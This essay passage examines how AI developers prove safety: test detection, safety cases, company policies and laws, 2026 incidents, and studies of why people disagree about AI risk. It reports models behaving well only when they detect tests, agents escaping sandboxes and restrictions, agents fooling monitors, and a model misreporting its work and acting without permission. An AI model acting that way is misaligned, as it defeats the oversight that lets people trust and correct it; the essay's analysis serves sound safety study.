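The most serious difficulty is that a model may detect when it is being tested. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues cited evidence that models sometimes could. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. If it detects nine tests in ten, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials count, and they support an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. If it detects every test, even a million clean trials give no evidence of how it behaves outside tests. A company that doesn't know what share of tests its model detects can't work out what limit its trials support.

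Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, says that passing a safety test may itself be evidence that a model is deceptive. This is true only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than an honest one. An honest model may make clumsy mistakes that a deceptive one would avoid, so very good results could be suspicious in some tests. In most tests, though, a pass is better read as weak evidence of safety or no evidence. Navaie argues more convincingly that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do.

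### Safety cases

Since tests are not enough, some writers want developers to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent repair software inside a bank. Its main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe in that bank for six months. It could support this with three smaller claims and give evidence for each:

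- The agent cannot reach the payment system. Security experts tried to reach it from the agent's account and failed.
- A monitor will notice if the agent misbehaves. It caught 99 of 100 harmful actions that testers planted.
- Staff can shut the agent down quickly. They did so within a minute in every drill.

A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. She might ask whether the planted actions resembled what a clever agent would do, or whether the drills took place at night. If the bank later gives the agent access to customers' emails, the old safety case no longer applies.

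The weak point is often how the claims combine. If the barrier around the payment system fails once in 100 attempts and the monitor misses one harmful action in 100, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts, provided the failures are independent. But an agent clever enough to get past the barrier may also be able to fool the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the barrier, both fail once in 200 attempts.

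Wasil and colleagues suggest using evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Researchers could train two models to give the same answers in a set of cases, one because it follows instructions and the other because it detects signs that it is being watched. Developers would then have to tell the models apart from their internal workings alone. A developer who could do this reliably would have a way to deal with models that can detect when they are being tested. In 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues found no example of this kind of research meaningfully strengthening an argument for safety.

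A safety case also needs an independent reviewer, because the company that writes it wants to go ahead. AI research has little tradition of independent checking. In a pilot sample of ten papers on making AI follow human intentions, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, and he classified the papers alone, but if such checks were common, at least one would probably have appeared.

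### Where the burden lay at the end of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have signed.

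The statement explicitly calls for a ban, so it can't be accused of disguising one as a demand for proof. Its standard is so high that no single company could meet it with a good safety case alone, since experts would also have to agree and the public would have to consent. The statement doesn't specify how many experts make a consensus or who would measure public support. As a result, a few stubborn experts could block a safe technology, or a government could declare a consensus that does not exist.

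Company safety policies place a lighter burden on developers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an AI company first piloted such a policy in September 2023, and twelve companies later had one. Typically, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation with oversight from a board committee, so the developer itself judges whether it has met its burden of proof.

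A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense for a company that thinks a careless rival would take its place, but it removes the burden of proving that safeguards are adequate when competition is closest.

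In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power do not have. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to block training if the models do so too often. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training.

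On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers show they have enough safeguards before building models above agreed levels of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). At the first level, developers would have to show that people can reliably monitor the model. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

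A leading developer has accepted the burden of proof in principle, but much of the rule is missing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity level.

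Existing laws mostly require developers to produce evidence rather than prove safety. Under the EU AI Act, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Unlike drug companies, they do not need a regulator's approval before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows both laws, covers models it has released and only some risks from those it uses internally, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a test.

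| Rule | What developers must show or do | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Safety and control, to the satisfaction of most experts | Scientists and the public |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Sufficient safeguards for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by its board |
| OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | Sufficient safeguards before each new level | Not settled |
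| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | The developer at first, with regulators able to step in |
| White House accord | Keep internal controls and accept audits | Outside auditors, without legal force |

Under the laws and the accord, a company can usually still release a model when the evidence about it is inconclusive, and a government that objects has to justify its objection. Even OpenAI now wants stricter rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written for the company, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Such rules could place the same burden on every competitor, which a company's own policy cannot do.

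### What the incidents of 2026 say about developers' assurances

OpenAI had several kinds of assurances in 2026, and some failed. During limited internal use, a model for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model behave more safely in real use. This is a good example of learning by doing, but it was possible only because people noticed the failures and could contain them.

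The attack on Hugging Face disproved another assurance, that a sandbox (an isolated test environment) would contain the agents. OpenAI strengthened its defences. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that the company had also delayed its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment". Yet in September another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. This escape did far less harm than the first, but it shows that closing the known gaps doesn't prove there are no others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

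GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a developer's tests can also work. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these problems before release and cancelled the launch, which shows that a company can act on bad results even while competing with other developers.

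One cancelled model is limited evidence, though. Altman said it would not have been good for users, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety reason. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have made the same choice about a model that customers loved. The tests also showed only that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is safe.

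Outsiders hear mainly about the problems companies find and choose to disclose, so they cannot tell how many others exist. The incidents are therefore a reason to take developers' evidence seriously without letting them make the final judgment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. This could make their evidence easier to compare, but if the companies also control the body, they will still be judging themselves.

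## What the two sides disagree about when they are studied

Better evidence from AI developers would help settle the dispute only if the two sides disagree about facts. They might instead disagree about values or have different attitudes to risk. Suppose two friends can't agree whether to fly home in an old aeroplane. One may think it is more likely to crash, or may care less about getting home tonight. They might also agree on both, but one may want a larger margin of safety before risking death. An engineer's report would help them only if they disagree about how safe the plane is.

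### What podcast guests argued

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what people say in public to find the sources of disagreement. They first posted the paper in December 2025. The September 2026 revision covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, often about science and technology.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, and a third checked the summaries and combined them. The models then divided the summaries of 364 guest appearances into 1,943 conclusions and the premises that supported them. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models supplied a premise that the argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts but only 57.5% of their value judgments.

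On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched for the premises that conflicted. Koçak and colleagues call a conflict a root disagreement if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other differences.

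| Kind of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gradual development gives people time to add safeguards | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past fact | No complex software has stayed free of bugs forever | 39% | 19% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 17% | 11% |
| Definition | Permanent control of AI is like a perpetual motion machine | about 5% | about 4% |

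About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only about one in nine concerned values. The guests cited many facts about the present and the past but disagreed about them less often than the number of such premises would suggest. The thousands of pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each conclusion appears in many of them. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions and still found an excess of disagreements about causes and forecasts.

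Other debates about AI had different patterns. Forecasts made up almost half of the root disagreements about jobs, where the main question was whether new work would replace old work as it had before. Values played a larger role in the debate about AI companions, where they made up about a third of the disagreements. One guest reported that chatbots made people less lonely, and another did not dispute the measurements but thought a real human relationship was better. That debate had few conclusions on each side, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

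The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree mainly about causes. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards at each stage, and thinks well-behaved AIs could stop dangerous ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and thinks permanent control would require software that never has a serious fault. They differ little in their values, but they would give a government very different advice.

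The most common pessimistic argument among the guests, made by twelve speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for people. Ten optimistic speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave animals because engineers design it. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as a question of whether AI is an artifact its makers can control or a process whose results they can't foresee.

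The percentages depend on some doubtful judgments. For example, the models classed Yampolskiy's statement that existential risks allow no second chance as a factual premise, though it follows from the meaning of "existential". They also treated it as conflicting with LeCun's claim that good AIs could be used against rogue ones, but LeCun could accept it and still think that good AIs would act before the damage became permanent.

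Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries and had no reservations about 196 of them. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the students did not check how the models compared one speaker's argument with another's. The study also covers only what guests said on one podcast, where many conversations are technical. A guest could talk about forecasts in public while caring more about something else. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover many unstated values, but a model can recover only values that the argument implies.

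The choice of topic matters more, because the comparison covers views about how dangerous AI is and doesn't directly cover views about how fast companies should develop it. People will naturally defend a view about danger with causes and forecasts. Two people who both expected a 5% risk of extinction could disagree about whether to accept it because one valued longer lives more, yet they would not count as disagreeing in this comparison. The low share of values is therefore good evidence about why people disagree about the danger, but weaker evidence about why accelerationists and risk-focused writers want different policies.

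### Eight weeks of argument

Opponents are more likely to reveal unstated values when they can question each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

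For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main forecast was the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This table gives the median forecasts.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
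| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small change in the concerned group owed little to the sceptics. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement.

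The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow, including how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

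Over a thousand years, the two sides' forecasts were much closer together. The severe harms in that question included extinction, the loss of half of the world's population and very low well-being, so its figures can't be compared directly with the forecasts for 2100. The sceptics also saw danger in AI, but they expected much of it to come later, which would give people more time to learn how to prevent it.

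Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics more, and a no would reassure the concerned participants. But the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

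Even a very informative question may leave most of the disagreement unresolved. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower this estimate to 6.2%. Without that news, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 25%, or the participant should already have changed the estimate. A sceptic who starts at 1% would rise to 3.4% after similarly surprising bad news. So if both got the news that would move them most, their estimates would still differ by almost a factor of two.

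The groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI follow human intentions, while sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power or help to develop lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics had asked for, but participants made their forecasts three years earlier, so the forecasts can't show how much the attack would have changed anyone's mind.

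Later publications have added little on whether argument can close the gap. The journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same 2023 collaboration. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which discussion also changed few minds.

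A September 2025 follow-up to that tournament compared forecasts with events. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, both groups had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to test results that AI then achieved. These errors weaken the assumption that AI will change slowly. But a sceptic can admit being wrong about test results and still doubt that AI will kill everyone, which is probably why progress in AI abilities was such a weak crux.

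The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't represent everyone with a view about AI. The groups also differed in expertise and in whom they knew. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence, but people may also want to agree with their friends.

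### How feelings connect risk and reward

People may disagree about how dangerous a technology is partly because they feel differently about it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their general feeling about a technology, or "affect", as a short cut for judging both its risks and its benefits. For example, people who like nuclear power will tend to think it is safer and more useful than people who dislike it do.

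In reality, danger and benefit often increase together. People sometimes accept a very dangerous technology because it is very useful, but they usually ban or abandon one that is dangerous and has little use. The very dangerous technologies still in use should therefore have large benefits more often than small ones.

In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. Half had about five seconds for each rating, and the others could take as long as they liked. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to think, time pressure should strengthen the inverse relationship between their ratings of risk and benefit.

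The correlation between the two ratings was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. Across students rating the same item, it averaged −0.37 for those in a hurry and −0.12 for the others. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two ratings moved in exactly opposite directions, and zero would mean no linear relationship. The difference was greatest for alcoholic drinks, with a correlation of −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. Across each student's ratings of different items, time pressure made less difference, and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

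The second experiment tested whether information about a technology's risks would change people's judgment of its benefits, and vice versa. Finucane and colleagues had 219 students in Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student then read short passages saying that either the risks or the benefits were high or low, and rated the technologies again. The passage on the benefits of nuclear power, for example, mentioned its independence from imported oil and its ability to meet growing demand, but not accidents or waste.

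After reading only about high benefits, students rated all three technologies as less risky on average. Information about risk also changed how students rated benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0.

The effect was inconsistent. The passages changed the rating they were meant to change in only half the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. Information about low benefits did not raise perceived risk for nuclear power or food preservatives.

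In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They again found that perceived risks and benefits moved in opposite directions, except that information about low benefits did not change perceived risk. This makes the main finding much more reliable. But they point out that neither they nor the original experimenters showed that feelings cause the effect. Some participants may instead have reasoned that a power source that replaces oil and coal also removes their dangers.

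The second experiment did not include AI, but the same habit would be especially misleading where reward and risk come from the same ability, as with Jones's AI biochemists. People who hear that AI could cure cancer may conclude that it is safe, and people who hear that it could design a virus may conclude that the promised cures are hype. Both would be wrong, because evidence that AI is very good at biochemistry is a reason to expect more reward and more danger.

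Several leading participants in the debate don't show this pattern. Soares and Amodei both think AI could bring great benefits and also consider it very dangerous. Andreessen's manifesto does combine high hopes with little fear of catastrophe, but his position alone can't show whether he reached it through feeling or argument.

Asking the same people to rate AI's benefits and its dangers would only partly test whether feelings guide their judgments. People who expect AI to become very powerful have a reason to rate both highly, while a general liking or dislike of AI would raise one rating and lower the other. If the two effects were equally strong, the ratings would be uncorrelated even though many people were relying on their feelings. An experiment like the one in Oregon would be more informative. People could read about AI's medical uses and then estimate the chance that someone loses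 control of it.

### Barnett's two questions

Matthew Barnett, who had answered Elmore by defending technological progress as a general rule, suggests asking how much risk fast AI development adds and how much its potential benefits are worth. He thinks this is more useful than asking which side is in denial. Accelerationists may want to play down the dangers and their opponents the benefits, and he sees no reason to assume that either side is more biased. Even without any bias, the people who push hardest for speed would probably be those who worry least about the risks.

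The studies support keeping the questions separate. Most of the disagreement they found was about how dangerous AI is, so a debate that starts with values could miss it. But both studies covered the danger of AI in general, not how much of it comes from speed. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if companies hurry and 19% if they go slowly, while another puts it at 5% and 1%. The first is more worried about AI, but the second has more reason to slow it down, because they think speed adds four percentage points of risk, while the first thinks it adds only one.

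How much the disagreement about risk matters depends on the expected benefits. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final forecast of the risk was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. In Charles Jones's model, when extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly, the planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9% for fast growth alone. By that standard, going ahead is justified on the sceptics' forecast but not on the concerned group's. If AI also halved mortality, the limit would rise to 29%, and going ahead would be justified on both forecasts. Someone who gave great weight to future generations might set the limit below 0.12% and hold back on either forecast.

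Some of the sceptics would accept only a low level of risk too. One said that a 1% risk is high, and another that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. They could support strong precautions even if they never agreed with the concerned group about the probability. So someone can be sceptical about AI extinction without being an accelerationist.

Because of the affect heuristic, people may not answer Barnett's questions separately. News of a successful AI-designed drug could make them think fast development is less dangerous, although the news contains no information about safety. One remedy is to ask people to write down their estimate of the added risk before discussing the benefits, and then to ask what evidence about the danger would change it. This would make it easier to notice when good news about medicine had changed their estimate, though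 it wouldn't remove their feelings.

Attitude to risk is harder to fit into the two questions. Two people may agree that fast development adds one percentage point of risk and that its benefits are worth slightly more than the expected loss. One may go ahead, while the other, who gives extra weight to the worst outcome, refuses. Barnett could treat this difference as part of what the benefits are worth, but it is not the same as a disagreement about how good longer lives would be. In the podcast study, a wish for a larger safety margin would count as a value, so the 11% share can't show how much of the dispute comes from attitude to risk.

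The question about added risk may also have no single answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, but there isn't enough information to choose a single number. CSET recommends reporting both ends of the range.

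If the added risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and the benefits justify a risk of up to 5%, Barnett's questions don't settle whether to go ahead. The decision then depends on which side has to prove its case. The two groups of forecasters also disagreed about that, according to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024).
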